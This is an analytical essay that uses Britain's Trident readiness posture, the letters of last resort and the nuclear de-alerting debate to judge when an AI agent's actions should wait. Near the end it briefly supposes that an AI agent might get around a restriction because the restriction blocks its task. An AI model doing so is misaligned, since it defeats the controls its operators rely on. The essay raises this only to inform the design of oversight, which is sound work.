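# Deliberate delay in Britain's Trident force as a precedent for delaying AI actions

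## The Trident posture and the comparison with AI

Trident is a submarine-launched nuclear missile system and Britain's only means of delivering its own nuclear weapons. One submarine is always on patrol. The British government says that this submarine is at several days' notice to fire and that its missiles have no targets. People who design or evaluate AI systems face a seemingly similar question about whether software that can move money or destroy data should have to wait before doing so. The British practice is an appealing precedent because a state has chosen to be slow where the stakes are extremely high. Its relevance to AI depends on what the British delay consists of and how closely an AI system's action resembles a missile launch.

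### The British force

The Royal Navy has four Vanguard-class submarines, based at Faslane on the west coast of Scotland. The class entered service in 1994, and the new Dreadnought class is due to replace it from the early 2030s. At least one British submarine with nuclear missiles has been at sea at all times since April 1969, which officials call continuous at-sea deterrence. The patrols are meant to ensure that Britain could still retaliate after a surprise attack, because an enemy can find and destroy a submarine in port, but one hidden in the ocean would survive. This matters for delay because a force that an enemy cannot easily destroy is under less pressure to fire early.

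Each boat can carry 16 Trident II D5 missiles. In its 2024 yearbook, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) estimated that the boat on patrol carries about 40 warheads. *World nuclear forces*, a chapter by Hans Kristensen and Matt Korda in SIPRI's 2026 yearbook, estimates that Britain had 225 warheads in total in January 2026, with 120 of them on missiles or at bases with operational forces.

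The Trident missile, meaning the rocket and its guidance system, is American, but Britain designs its own warhead, the part that explodes. In *Trident Missiles*, a written answer to Parliament, the defence minister Luke Pollard (2026) explained that Britain "buys title to an agreed number" of missiles from a stock it shares with the United States, and that they are maintained at Kings Bay in Georgia.

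Only the Prime Minister can authorise the use of these weapons, even when the submarine is acting as part of a NATO response, according to the UK government's question-and-answer page *The UK's nuclear deterrent*. The page also says that the instruction to fire would use British equipment and codes. John Gower's paper *United Kingdom nuclear weapon command control and communications* adds that the communications system has several paths and fall-backs so that the Prime Minister can send a decision to launch at any time. Britain has therefore not built delay into the system that carries the order.

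### The two official claims

The UK government's *Integrated Review of Security, Defence, Development and Foreign Policy 2021* says that a submarine on patrol is "at several days' notice to fire" and that Britain has not aimed its missiles at any country since 1994.

Notice to fire is the time the navy allows a submarine to get ready to launch. It describes how ready the crew must be before any order comes, just as an ambulance crew at five minutes' notice must be able to leave within five minutes of a call. For British missile submarines, the notice was a matter of minutes during the Cold War. Officially, it has been several days since the government relaxed it in a 1998 defence review, and public statements don't give a more exact figure.

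De-targeting means keeping target coordinates out of a missile's guidance system until someone needs them. A Trident missile can carry several warheads, and it releases each on a course worked out by its own guidance system. The warheads then fall without steering themselves, so the coordinates that Britain leaves out are the missile's. Popular accounts often say mistakenly that the warheads are untargeted, an error the official wording avoids. De-targeting describes only what is in the guidance system on an ordinary day, so Britain can still have plans for whom it might strike.

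Any delay of days in the British posture comes from the notice to fire. De-targeting adds almost no delay, since SIPRI notes that loading the coordinates would take only moments. It may still be worth having against accidents, because a missile launched by mistake would not have a city's coordinates in it. The UK government credits the two measures jointly in its *Draft national report pursuant to actions 20 and 21* (2025), submitted to the other members of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, writing that together they "lengthen the decision-making timeline and reduce the risk of inadvertent escalation".

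American submarines carry the same type of missile, also without targets, and SIPRI reports that they can launch in minutes. Britain's delay of days therefore comes from how the government chooses to operate its submarines, not from the missile. The government could change that delay.

The government has not repeated the two claims everywhere, so it is fair to ask whether they still hold. It left them out of the policy summary in its Strategic Defence Review of 2025, which the NPT Briefing Book's *Declared Nuclear Policies by NPT NWSs* (2026) reprints, and out of *The UK's nuclear deterrent*, its illustrated guide for members of Parliament from August 2026. The most likely explanation is brevity, since the 2025 review describes nuclear policy as "unchanged" and the guide carries a note that it is a summary, not a full statement of policy. Still, the government says it keeps the posture under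 constant review, and outsiders have no obvious way to check how ready a submerged submarine is. SIPRI reports the figure of several days as Britain's own claim.

### From instruction to action in an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI model that acts through software tools, for example by sending messages, moving money or changing files. The model itself only produces text, so someone has to connect it to a program that gives it a list of tools and scans its output for requests to use them. When the model writes a request in the agreed form, the program carries it out and returns the result to the model, which then writes its next request. A long task can take hundreds of these rounds.

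One round of the loop often takes seconds, most of them spent producing the text. The deletion or payment itself may take a few thousandths of a second. The loop doesn't pause between the request and the act unless somebody has programmed it to.

Suppose a manager at an online shop tells an agent to clear out old customer records, meaning those of people who have bought nothing for five years. The agent checks how the database is laid out, finds 40,000 customers whose last order is more than five years old, and writes a command to delete their records. But the shop also sells subscriptions and keeps those payments in a separate table from orders, so several thousand of the 40,000 are people who pay every month. The manager's request was reasonable and the agent understood it. If the program runs the command at once, the records will be gone before anyone has looked at the list, and the shop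 will probably first learn of the mistake when a customer complains.

A holding period is a deliberate wait between the authorisation of an AI agent's action and its execution. An action is authorised when someone entitled to make the decision agrees that it may go ahead. In the example, the manager sees a line such as "delete 40,000 inactive customers" and approves it. With a one-day holding period, the program would queue the approved command and send the list to the people who look after the data. A colleague in billing could then open the list, recognise some of the subscribers and cancel the deletion.

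The manager's original request was not an authorisation in this sense, because nobody knew yet which records it would cover. The distinction is harder to apply when a firm gives its agent standing permission to delete whatever records the agent judges to be old, because no person then approves the particular deletion. The firm has to treat the permission as covering each command the agent submits, and start the delay when the agent submits it.

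### The lesson in its strongest form

The argument from Trident to AI is that if a state can wait days before its gravest action, an AI system can wait before its own, because delay is harder to justify for Trident than for AI.

Very few organisations have a stronger reason to act quickly than a nuclear force. Its opponent may be trying to destroy it, and if it waits too long it may be unable to reply. Yet Britain has kept its force at several days' notice for more than a quarter of a century. It has insisted throughout that its deterrent is credible, and it presents the extra time to other governments as a benefit. The online shop has no such opponent, and it loses almost nothing if it deletes its old records on Thursday instead of Wednesday. On this view, the burden of proof lies with whoever wants the agent to act immediately.

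Comparing the decision-makers also seems to support delaying AI actions. A British launch needs the decision of one identifiable person, who answers to Parliament and can consult advisers. An AI agent's commands come from a model whose mistakes even its developers cannot fully predict. If an accountable person's decision is subject to a delay of days, it is hard to see why a model's commands should take effect without any delay.

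No Prime Minister has ever ordered a nuclear strike, so nobody has seen a delay of several days stop a mistaken one. Britain's experience is evidence that a state can tolerate the drawbacks of such a posture in peacetime, but much weaker evidence that it would use the extra time well.

Beyond that, AI actions differ from a missile launch in three ways that could spoil the comparison:

- **They can be copied.** The same model, with the same blind spot about subscriptions, may be at work in thousands of firms.
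- **They can run in parallel.** Britain normally has one submarine on patrol and always has one person who can order it to fire. A single company's agents might submit more actions in an hour than its staff could read in a week.
- **People can often reverse them.** The shop may have a backup of its customer records. Nobody can call back a Trident missile.

Some of these differences strengthen the case for delay, and others weaken it. Copying an AI and running the copies in parallel makes a mistake larger, but it also makes a delay harder to use, because someone has to review the waiting actions. A delay may be unnecessary if an action can be reversed.

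### Three places to put a delay

"Delay" can mean a wait at any of three points, and much of the trouble with the Trident comparison comes from confusing them.

| Delay | When it falls | In the British force | In the customer-records example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readiness | Before authorisation | Several days' notice to fire | The agent cannot delete anything until an administrator gives it the power to, which takes a day |
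| Holding period | Between authorisation and execution | No fixed wait in the official statements | The approved deletion stays in a queue for a day |
| Undo window | After execution | None | The shop keeps a copy of the deleted records for 30 days |

People can change readiness ahead of time. A government that sees a crisis coming can bring its submarine to shorter notice before deciding whether to fire, and the crew would then have little left to prepare if an order came later. Similarly, once the shop's administrator has given the agent the power to delete, the day's delay no longer applies to that command or any later one until someone takes the power away. Low readiness therefore gives people time to ask whether they are likely to want this kind of action, but not to reconsider the specific action they choose.

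A holding period does allow that second look, because it starts only when there is a particular command to examine. The colleague in billing could spot the subscribers because their names were on a list. If the agent had instead waited a day to get the power to delete, before it had searched for anything, she would have had no list to read.

The undo window is a period after execution in which someone can still reverse an action in full. Its advantage is that people may notice the mistake from its effects. Subscribers who find that they cannot log in write to the shop, and the shop restores their records from the copy. But if the agent had also emailed the 40,000 people to tell them that their accounts were closed, restoring the records would not unsend the emails, so the shop would have had no undo window for them.

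Britain's several days belong in the first row of the table, and the wait that would have saved the shop's subscribers belongs in the second. If an order to fire came without warning, there might still be days before launch, but the crew would spend them preparing, with no guarantee that anyone would use them to reconsider. Britain's several days' notice therefore does not show that a state has accepted a pause after deciding to act. Anyone who cites Trident in support of a holding period has to show separately that the reasons which make low readiness tolerable for a submarine also make a wait tolerable after a decision has been made.

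## Where the days of delay lie in a British launch

Much of what the public knows about a British launch comes from John Gower, a retired rear admiral. He commanded two submarines and was later the Ministry of Defence's senior policy officer for the system that carries the Prime Minister's orders. The government kept the whole system secret until 2008, when the Cabinet Office released some of its procedures to a BBC radio programme, *The Human Button*. Gower used only public information in his 2019 paper and deduced parts of his account from government policy. He also firmly supports the force. His account still shows where the days could fall, because that depends more on the order of the steps than on their secret details.

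### From the Prime Minister to the missile

Gower expects that in a crisis the Prime Minister would make the submarine on patrol readier before deciding whether to fire. The Prime Minister can order the crew to be ready to fire at shorter notice and have the navy send them more information about targets. Nobody outside would notice, because the submarine is at sea anyway. Gower sees this as one of the main strengths of the force, since the Prime Minister can prepare to fire without making the crisis worse.

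If the Prime Minister then considers firing, whether Britain would be acting alone or at NATO's request, officials give a detailed briefing on the options. A small group of ministers and officials advises the Prime Minister. According to Gower, the armed forces have no formal role in the advice or the decision, except to say whether they could carry out each option. In a crisis the Prime Minister may also name deputies, who could take the decision if an attack killed the Prime Minister.

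A decision to fire becomes a written message. The message contains the date and time of launch, any special instructions, and the designators, which are labels that identify the package of targets to the submarine's weapon system.

The Prime Minister sends the message from one of several secure sites in and around London, the main one being a bunker deep beneath the Ministry of Defence. After the Prime Minister authenticates the message, proving that it comes from the person entitled to give the order, two authorised operators handle it together at every stage. It goes out by several radio routes, at least one of which can survive a devastating nuclear attack on Britain. On the submarine, two officers, neither of them the captain, authenticate and decode it using two separate sets of codes that match the ones used in London.

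The submarine then moves to a place where it can fire undetected, and waits for the launch time in the message. It comes to launch depth. Its navigation system passes the submarine's exact position to the missile, and the countdown runs. Expanding gas throws the missile out of the sea, and its first motor ignites. About two minutes later the missile is travelling at more than six kilometres a second, and nobody can redirect or destroy it.

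### The steps that could take days

| Stage | Could days pass? | Who or what sets the time |
|---|---|---|
| Shortening the notice to fire | Yes | The Prime Minister chooses when to start; the crew then needs time to prepare |
| Briefing and decision | Yes, if the crisis allows | The Prime Minister, under pressure from events |
| Authenticating and sending the order | Not by design | The operators and the radio routes |
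| Waiting for the ordered launch time | Only if the order sets a late time | The Prime Minister |
| Countdown and launch | No | The submarine's equipment |

Once a submarine is fully ready, the steps after the order can be quick. During the Cold War, British submarines could fire within minutes of the crew receiving authorisation, according to Cerniello's *Britain Releases Defense Review Calling for a 'Minimum Deterrent'*. Most of the days of delay in today's posture therefore come before anyone has authorised a launch, in the first row of the table.

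Suppose, for illustration, that "several days" means four. As a crisis builds, the Prime Minister orders the crew to the highest readiness on a Monday, and they are ready by Friday. If the Prime Minister decides to fire on Sunday, the launch could follow within minutes because the four days of preparation are already over. Those days would fall between the order to fire and the launch only if the Prime Minister had not raised readiness first, for example because an attack came without warning.

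Even then, the crew would not have to use all four days. Notice to fire is the maximum time the crew may take to get ready. A holding period is a minimum, so an AI agent's approved command must stay in the queue for the whole day even if everything is ready in a second. This is the most fundamental difference between the British delay and the delay that people want to build for AI, and it is easy to miss in the phrase "several days' notice".

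Some of the delay might be the time it takes for the order to reach the submarine. Gower explains that high readiness requires a crew to receive radio messages from Britain continuously, and that crews did so from the early days of Polaris, Trident's predecessor, until relatively recently. A crew at several days' notice presumably has more freedom to be out of contact. If so, part of the delay in a surprise attack would pass before the crew received the order, and they could not use that time to reconsider it.

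The fourth row of the table looks most like a holding period. Since the order contains a launch time, a Prime Minister could in principle decide on Tuesday to launch on Thursday and leave two days to reconsider. Gower reports that officials would advise against it. A radio message cancelling the strike might not reach a hidden submarine in time, and because the crew keeps radio silence, London could not count on a reply confirming receipt. Officials would advise a Prime Minister with any doubt to withhold the order until what Gower calls "the last safe moment". British practice puts deliberation before the order because nobody can rely on withdrawing it afterwards.

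This reason does not apply to most AI actions. When the online shop's manager approves the deletion of 40,000 customer records, the command can wait in a queue on the shop's own computers, where the colleague in billing can cancel it and immediately confirm that it has been removed. Gower's reasoning would apply if the shop had to send the command to somebody else's system and could not reliably take it back. In that case, the manager should delay approval until the checks are done.

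### Who may question an order

The officers who decode the order check that it is genuine. Two former submariners have argued bitterly over whether anyone on board should also ask if the order is right.

Robert Forsyth, who served as second in command of a Polaris submarine, replied to Gower's paper with a legal objection. He argued that an officer cannot escape responsibility for an unlawful attack by citing an order, so the captain must judge whether the strike would do disproportionate harm to civilians. But a captain on patrol has no chance to ask questions and may not know what the targets are. Forsyth also disclosed that on patrol he and his fellow officer had agreed not to fire unless they had positive signs that Britain was under attack.

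Gower replied that this was insubordination. He wrote that, if Forsyth's account was true, the two men had broken the Prime Minister's trust and left a gap in the security of Britain and NATO at the height of the Cold War.

The legal question is open to argument, but the exchange makes clear that the official design gives nobody below the Prime Minister the job of deciding whether a genuine order is a good idea. Forsyth and his colleague privately supplied such a check, and a senior official regarded it as a fault. The billing colleague in the shop, by contrast, is useful only because the firm has given her the right to refuse something her manager has approved. A designer who wants a second look at AI actions has to create a role that the British chain of command deliberately leaves out.

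### What de-targeting changes

A Trident missile follows a route set before launch, which its guidance system corrects in flight by sighting on the stars. To set the route, the system needs the submarine's position and the target coordinates, which take only moments to load. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2024) explain in *United Kingdom nuclear weapons, 2024* that the navy keeps the coordinates in the submarine's launch control centre and the crew would have to load them into the missiles' guidance systems before a launch.

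At least a large set of the target coordinates is therefore already on the submarine. Gower deduces that each submarine sails with all it needs to strike a wide range of possible adversaries. It has to, because by the time of a launch the Prime Minister may be dead and London out of contact. He adds that the Prime Minister can also have new target information sent during the patrol.

The arrangement was similar in the Cold War, when submarines carried several sets of target tapes for the crew to feed into the onboard computers. American planners prepared some of the tapes for NATO's war plans, and British staff prepared others for a possible strike by Britain alone. Kristensen and colleagues think the ability to destroy Moscow is probably still the main principle of British targeting, even though the missiles are untargeted.

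### Whether the crew needs the days

Sources disagree about the reason for the several days of delay. A country profile by the Arms Control Association, an American research group, describes the missiles as requiring several days of preparation before launch, which many readers would take to mean slow physical work, like fuelling a rocket. Kristensen and colleagues write instead that the delay exists "more for political reasons than technical limitations" and that the navy could rapidly bring the missiles to full readiness in a crisis.

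The second view fits the other evidence better, including the readiness of American submarines with the same missile. Trident's motors burn solid fuel, so the missiles need no fuelling before launch, and Gower reports that the warheads stay on them for the roughly ten years the submarine is in service between major refits. He also says that every submarine on patrol spends part of its time at very high readiness so that the crew can practise. During those periods the missiles are presumably not days away from launch. The government allowed for this in its original announcement in 1998, when it said the submarine would "normally" be at several days' notice.

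Part of the delay may still be physical. As the 1998 decision shows, one purpose of the lower readiness was to let submarines do other work, and a crew that is surveying the seabed or exercising with other ships may need time to stop, move away and hide. How long that would take is not public, but it would depend on what the navy had asked the crew to do that week, so the length of the delay is again a matter of policy.

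### No outside lock, and orders written in advance

Some countries fit their nuclear weapons with permissive action links, which are locks that open only when the crew enters a code supplied from outside. Such a lock could enforce a delay that nobody on board could skip, because the people holding the code could withhold it until a set time had passed. According to Gower, British Trident has no permissive action links, either physical or electronic. The codes mentioned in official British statements are used to prove that a message is genuine, not to unlock the missiles.

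The crew can therefore physically launch without London's involvement. The checks against this are procedures and the need for several people to act together. Kristensen and colleagues accept that these checks would be numerous and complex, but find the arrangement worrying given reports of drug abuse, bullying and operating errors on the submarines, and the navy's dismissal of one submarine's captain in 2024.

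Britain goes without locks so that a submarine crew can still fire in what it calls the last resort, when an enemy has destroyed the government and the means of sending orders. If the crew needed a code from London, an enemy who knew this might think a surprise attack worth trying. Each new Prime Minister, after a briefing from the Cabinet Office, writes a letter to the captain of each submarine with instructions for the last resort. Nobody else knows what is in the letters, but the options are said to include retaliating, placing the submarine under American command, sailing to Australia, and leaving the decision to the captain. The letter is supposed to deter an attack whatever its instructions, because no enemy can rule out that the Prime Minister has ordered a strike.

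A letter of last resort authorises action in advance, perhaps years before anyone acts on it, and in peacetime the Prime Minister can reconsider during that time. After an attack nobody would be left to change the instruction, so waiting longer would give no further chance to cancel it.

But the captain may open the letter only after a deliberate check, which Gower describes as a complex and exhaustive process with many steps that takes considerable time. The check is meant to establish whether Britain really has suffered a devastating strike, since a broken aerial or a transmitter fault could also produce silence. This is the closest thing in the British system to a holding period. It comes after the Prime Minister has written the instruction and before anyone carries it out, and it gives people time to check whether the facts match the case the Prime Minister had in mind.

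That is a better precedent for AI than the famous several days. An online shop that gives its agent standing permission to delete old records has also approved deletions in advance without seeing each case. Someone can check whether a particular customer is really inactive only when the agent is about to delete the record. The comparison is limited because the British process is for checking whether a single extraordinary event has happened, while the agent might need its facts checked hundreds of times a day. Gower gives no details of the process, so outsiders cannot judge how well it would work.

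### Why the government chose days

The new Labour government's *Strategic Defence Review* of July 1998 lengthened the Trident force's notice to fire from minutes to days. As part of the same post-Cold War reductions, it limited the force to one submarine on patrol at a time and cut that submarine's maximum load from 96 warheads to 48. The review also promised that the missiles "will not be targeted", though later governments have dated this practice to 1994. The first Vanguard submarine entered service in December of that year, so British Trident missiles have been untargeted for practically their whole time in service.

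The review gave two reasons for lowering readiness. The government judged that a lower state of alert was acceptable because the world had become much safer since the end of the Cold War. Crews at lower readiness could also do other things, such as exercises with other vessels, equipment trials and mapping the sea floor.

Neither reason was to give the Prime Minister time for second thoughts. That idea comes from the UK government's draft treaty report of 2025. Such time may be a real benefit, at least when a crisis comes too suddenly for anyone to have raised readiness in advance. But the government wrote the report more than 26 years after the decision, for countries that want nuclear states to show restraint, so it is weak evidence of what the people who chose the delay in 1998 intended.

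*Three-minute nuclear warning is now three days* (Carr-Brown, 2000), in the *Independent*, reported that Mike Hancock, a Liberal Democrat member of the Commons defence committee, had accused ministers of quietly downgrading Trident because the navy was overstretched. Hancock believed that the navy was using missile submarines for jobs normally done by its attack submarines. The ministry replied that there was nothing to fear, and analysts expected any nuclear conflict to build up recognisably, leaving ample time to target the missiles. The newspaper's "three days" is more exact than anything the government has said in public. Hancock's charge of stealth is hard to sustain, since ministers had published the change, but the review partly supports him because its second reason for the change was that it would free the submarines for other work.

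The reply about a build-up depends on Britain seeing the danger coming and using the warning to shorten the delay. An AI agent's operator often has no such warning. For example, a firm may have to block a fraudulent payment that its staff first hear of at four in the morning.

### The delays the government rejected

In 1998 the British government considered taking the submarines off continuous patrol and storing the warheads ashore, separately from the missiles. Either change would have created a physical delay that no Prime Minister could remove quickly. A submarine in port has to put to sea before it can hide, and missiles without warheads would have had to go back to the depot at Coulport, near Faslane, to be fitted with them.

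The government rejected both steps. According to the review text that Cerniello quoted, ending the patrols would create a risk of escalation if a submarine had to sail during a crisis, because the other side might take its departure as preparation for war. Removing the warheads would make the force more vulnerable, which the government thought especially serious for a country with only one nuclear system. Defence Secretary Geoff Hoon told Parliament that neither step was compatible with "a credible minimum deterrent", given "current circumstances" and a force based on submarines (Hansard, 1999).

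These arguments belong to a wider debate about de-alerting, meaning reversible steps that lengthen the time to launch. The government accepted a delay that the Prime Minister could cancel in secret and refused the delays that would have bound the Prime Minister in a crisis. A designer who wants an AI agent's delay to hold even when somebody senior is impatient wants something closer to the options Britain rejected.

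### The record from 1998 to 2026

Ministers said publicly that the change could be reversed. Lord Gilbert, a defence minister, told the House of Lords in July 1998 that the navy could quickly increase the force's readiness if necessary, according to Hansard. In March 2000 Hancock asked Hoon why the measure of readiness had changed from minutes to days. Hoon replied that the change had not affected Britain's ability to deter threats, and that the government could restore a higher state of alert "should it ever become necessary to do so" (Hansard, 2000).

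When the UK government restated the posture in its 2021 Integrated Review, it also raised its stockpile limit to 260 warheads and stopped publishing how many warheads and missiles it deploys, though it still volunteered the readiness of its submarines. It reaffirmed its general nuclear position in 2023. Readers can check the current official wording in the government's *UK National Report for the 11th Review Conference*, the final version of the 2025 draft treaty report, published on 26 February 2026.

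Since then the public guides have moved away from the subject. The 2022 version of the guide on the UK government's website stated the notice period, but the government replaced that guide in October 2025, calling it outdated. The government's August 2026 booklet leaves out both claims, and much of it is about jobs, factories and new submarines. The omission is not evidence for or against the claims, so the explicit statements, though older, are still the better source.

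### What nobody outside can check

The government will not say where its submarines are or how many are available. In an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Nuclear Submarines* (2026), the minister Al Carns declined in January to say how many attack submarines were at sea and explained that the policy covers submarines in general.

Outsiders can watch the base. In October 2026 campaigners who track the submarines counted three of the four Vanguards at sea at once, according to NukewatchUK's *Royal Navy Vanguard class nuclear armed submarine movements* (2026). The fourth was in a long refit. The group called this very rare and could only suggest possible explanations. It had last happened in 2022, according to Edwards's article for the Scottish news site The Ferret, *UK ‘escalating nuclear tensions’ with Trident submarines* (2026). That headline gives some support to the government's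 1998 argument that people may read an unusual departure as escalation.

Counting Britain's submarines does not show how much notice they need before they can fire. A crew could cut that notice from several days to a few minutes without changing how the submarine looks from the shore, and nobody can see it once it is submerged. Checking whether target coordinates are loaded is even harder, because the crew could load them in moments. Outsiders have to take the British delay on trust because they do not know what "several days" means, how quickly a crew could shorten it, or how often crews practise at high readiness. An AI company can ask for less trust by logging when someone approved each command and when it ran, and letting an auditor read the log.

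### What survives of the lesson

The process for opening the letters of last resort gives some support for checking the facts before acting on a standing permission. The launch sequence doesn't support a wait after authorisation, and nothing in the reasons given in 1998 suggests that Britain adopted its delay so that a leader could reconsider.

The case for low readiness is much stronger, because Britain has kept a force it regards as essential in that state since 1998. The shop's equivalent is an agent that normally cannot delete anything. Somebody gives it that power when there is a reason and takes it away afterwards. This doesn't catch a bad list of customers, but on most days the agent can't delete anything by mistake.

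In Britain the Prime Minister can end the delay, and the crew has no authority to do so alone. No lock enforces this rule, so it depends on trained people who know one another and would have to break their orders together. An AI agent may find a way around a restriction simply because it blocks the agent's task. The shop would therefore do better to keep the deletion credentials out of the agent's reach until the wait is over than to rely on telling it to wait.

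## The nuclear argument over when waiting is safe

Britain could relax its submarine's readiness because the government believed the boat would survive while the crew prepared to fire. The United States and Russia have far larger forces, and specialists have disputed since the 1990s whether those forces could safely do the same. Specialists on both sides of the dispute want leaders to have more time, but they disagree about whether slowing the weapons down would provide it. Their reasons help to show when an AI system can safely wait.

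### Minutes instead of days

Blair, Feiveson and von Hippel made one of the best-known cases for de-alerting in *Taking Nuclear Weapons off Hair-Trigger Alert* (1997). They wrote that a large share of American and Russian land-based missiles could lift off within a few minutes of an order and would then fly for about 25 minutes. Six American Trident submarines could fire roughly 1,000 warheads in less than 15 minutes. Brown and Lewis wrote in *Reframing the Nuclear De-alerting Debate* that the American launch process takes two minutes for a missile in a silo (an underground launch tube) and twelve for one on a submarine. The official figure for Britain's Trident submarines is several days.

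According to Blair and colleagues, about half of the American submarines at sea in 1997 were travelling to their stations on "modified alert", and their crews needed some 18 hours to reach full readiness. Blair and colleagues wanted every American submarine at sea to need at least 24 hours to launch its missiles, which was fairly close to the posture Britain adopted in 1998.

The pressure to act quickly comes mainly from land-based missiles, because silos can't move and the enemy knows where they are. A country may therefore plan to launch on warning, firing after its sensors detect an attack but before the enemy's warheads arrive. Blair's 2008 chapter, *De-alerting Strategic Forces*, gives missile flight times of 12 to 30 minutes. In *Playing for Time on the Edge of the Apocalypse* (2010), Christopher Ford, a former American nonproliferation official, calculates that Russian warheads might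 land about 20 minutes after the warning centre's briefing. Sending the order and igniting the missiles would take five to ten of those minutes, so the president would have perhaps ten to decide.

Neither country has officially committed itself to launching on warning, and both have forces that could retaliate later. But Blair argued, according to Ford, that the war plans mattered more than the official policy. Planners had to be able to destroy a long list of targets, and they could not count on doing so after an attack had wrecked the silos and the command system. A president with ten minutes left would therefore be under strong pressure to fire.

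### The rocket of January 1995

Advocates of de-alerting often point to a false alarm caused by a research rocket. On 21 December 1994 Norwegian scientists asked their foreign ministry to tell neighbouring countries about a launch due between 15 January and 10 February, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nuclear Close Calls* (2018). The notice never reached the Russian radar crews.

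On 25 January 1995, a rocket carrying instruments to study the northern lights took off from an island off northern Norway. Its fourth stage burned out 93 seconds later, according to RealClearHistory's *An Almost Nuclear War By Accident* (2018), and it kept climbing almost vertically. When it rose above the horizon, Russian radars detected it and could measure its position and speed but not its size. *Nuclear War and the Science Experiment of January 25, 1995* (Wright, 2015) explains that the rocket's upper stages moved much as the lower stages of a Trident would, so a computer identified it as a Trident. Its path also fitted a scenario that Russian officers feared, in which a single warhead explodes high in the atmosphere and blinds the radars before a larger attack.

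Blair and colleagues write that over the next few minutes the warning went up the chain of command to President Boris Yeltsin, who conferred with his advisers by telephone. The rocket's stages separated, which made it look like several missiles. After about eight minutes, only a few minutes before the deadline for a response, senior officers concluded that the rocket was heading far out to sea. The article also includes a timeline that is easy to misread, because from minute seven it describes a fictional scenario in which the Russian president orders an attack.

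It is uncertain how dangerous the real alarm was. Yeltsin announced the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. But Pavel Podvig, a specialist in Russian nuclear forces, doubts that the alarm reached Yeltsin on the day it happened. In an interview for Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn’t Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020), Podvig called it plausible that officials staged the briefcase scene afterwards. He also said that standard Russian procedure is to wait for nuclear explosions on Russian soil before retaliating, and he rated the danger of the incident three out of ten.

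The officers found the right answer by tracking the same object for longer. The 1995 alarm is therefore evidence that a few minutes can correct a mistake, though it is poor evidence that the world nearly ended.

Officers identified two other alarms as false by checking a second source of data. Forden's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* describes how American screens showed a massive Soviet attack in November 1979 after someone mistakenly loaded a training tape into the warning computer. In June 1980, a faulty chip made the screens show two missiles, then none, then 200. Both times, officers checked the data from satellites and radars and found no attack. In September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight on clouds for missile launches. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, refused to pass on the alert because he reasoned that nobody would start a war with only five missiles.

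Blair expressed the value of extra time mathematically in a 1993 book that Ford summarises. Leaders combine each warning with what they already believe, and a short deadline lets them do this only a few times, so their conclusion depends heavily on their starting belief. Suppose, for illustration, that an alarm is 100 times more likely if there is an attack than if there isn't. Leaders who first put the chance of attack at 1 in 10,000 should raise it to about 1 in 100. In a crisis they might start at 1 in 10, and the same alarm should then raise their estimate to about 92 in 100. If a second, independent sensor sees nothing, and that result is 100 times more likely without an attack, each estimate returns to where it started. Waiting for the second sensor therefore matters most in a crisis, although leaders may find it harder to wait then.

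### What could go wrong with slower missiles

The simplest proposal, which the Union of Concerned Scientists makes in *A Simple Method for Taking U.S. Land-Based Nuclear Missiles Off High Alert*, is to use a safety switch that maintenance crews already set when they enter a silo. While the switch is set, a launch command cannot ignite the missile, and someone has to enter the silo to reverse it. Using Blair's estimates of crew time, the group calculates that teams could restore all 450 American silo missiles in less than twelve hours. Blair's 2008 chapter also considers measures that cause much longer delays, up to storing the warheads in depots, which would take weeks or months to undo.

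Kathleen Bailey and Franklin Barish of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, opposed nearly all such measures. Their report, *De-Alerting of U.S. Nuclear Forces* (1998), makes six objections:

1. Slow forces invite attack, because an enemy could destroy them before they are ready. Each side would also race to get its forces ready before the other.
2. Crews would need expensive practice at restoring readiness, and governments might cut the money in peacetime.
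3. Altering weapons or storing their parts separately could make them less safe.
4. Thieves or saboteurs could get at warheads more easily once they are off their missiles.
5. Outsiders could not reliably check most of the measures. In a crisis, each side would treat the other's inspectors as enemy agents.
6. Unilateral steps would bypass negotiated arms control.

The last objection is about bargaining and has little to do with whether a delay is safe. Bailey and Barish also argue that codes, safes and the need for several people to act together already rule out an accidental or illegitimate launch. But as Wright points out, such safeguards don't help if the leader gives a genuine order because of a false alarm. An AI agent's operator faces the same problem when a manager approves a deletion based on a wrong list.

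Ford presents the dispute as a trade-off between two risks. De-alerting reduces the risk that somebody starts a war by mistake, but it may increase the risk that somebody starts one on purpose because the opponent looks unable to respond in time.

He also notes that supporters of de-alerting count the minutes between a warning and the decision to fire, while opponents count the days in a crisis before a leader has to do something that looks like preparation for war. If weapons take longer to get ready, that leader has to start preparing them sooner.

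Suppose two states each need 24 hours to make their missiles ready. One begins at noon, and the other notices and begins at 6 p.m. For six hours the next day, only the first can fire. Both know this in advance, so each has a reason to start at the first sign of trouble. Ford compares this with 1914, when Germany planned to win its opening battles before Russia finished mobilising its army, and the first moves to mobilise made war very hard to stop.

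Barack Obama promised during his presidential campaign to take American missiles off hair-trigger alert, but his administration kept them on alert. Its 2010 Nuclear Posture Review concluded that de-alerting could give an adversary a reason to attack before the missiles were ready again.

Blair had already replied in 2008 that the race already existed. Only about a third of each arsenal was then on launch-ready alert, and he expected a serious crisis to set off a "break-neck" rush to raise readiness. Common Dreams (2015) reports a different reply from a group of retired American and Russian generals, who argued that neither country would need to put its other missiles back on alert because both have forces that can survive a first strike. The Future of Life Institute likewise argues that the United States could leave its silo missiles off alert throughout a crisis because its submarines already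 deter an attack.

This reply is convincing about what leaders need to do, but a frightened president may still want every missile ready, whether or not it is needed. The reply also depends on the submarines, so it supports delay only for a country with something like them.

Ford thinks there is a further danger whether or not states can check each other's readiness. A state that sees its rival restoring readiness may join the race, and one that can't see may suspect cheating and secretly keep some missiles ready. Podvig would accept secrecy because, he argues in *Reducing the risk of accidental launch* (2005), verification prevents de-alerting from being effective. Britain's delay, which outsiders cannot check, comes close to what he recommends.

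### Giving the time to the leader

Brown and Lewis would leave some missiles ready to fire and change the orders instead. American planning requires the ability to respond promptly. Brown and Lewis want the president to ask for options that assume the forces will wait days or longer before any retaliation. Crews would exercise on that assumption, and staff would learn to draw up new options during the crisis. The submarines would stay on alert so that the president had time to confirm whether there had been an attack, along with its size and source.

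This avoids a race to restore readiness, because the missiles that remain on alert already have it. Its weakness is that nothing enforces the delay. The president could still order a launch within minutes, and a planner's assumption may have little influence on that decision once an alarm sounds.

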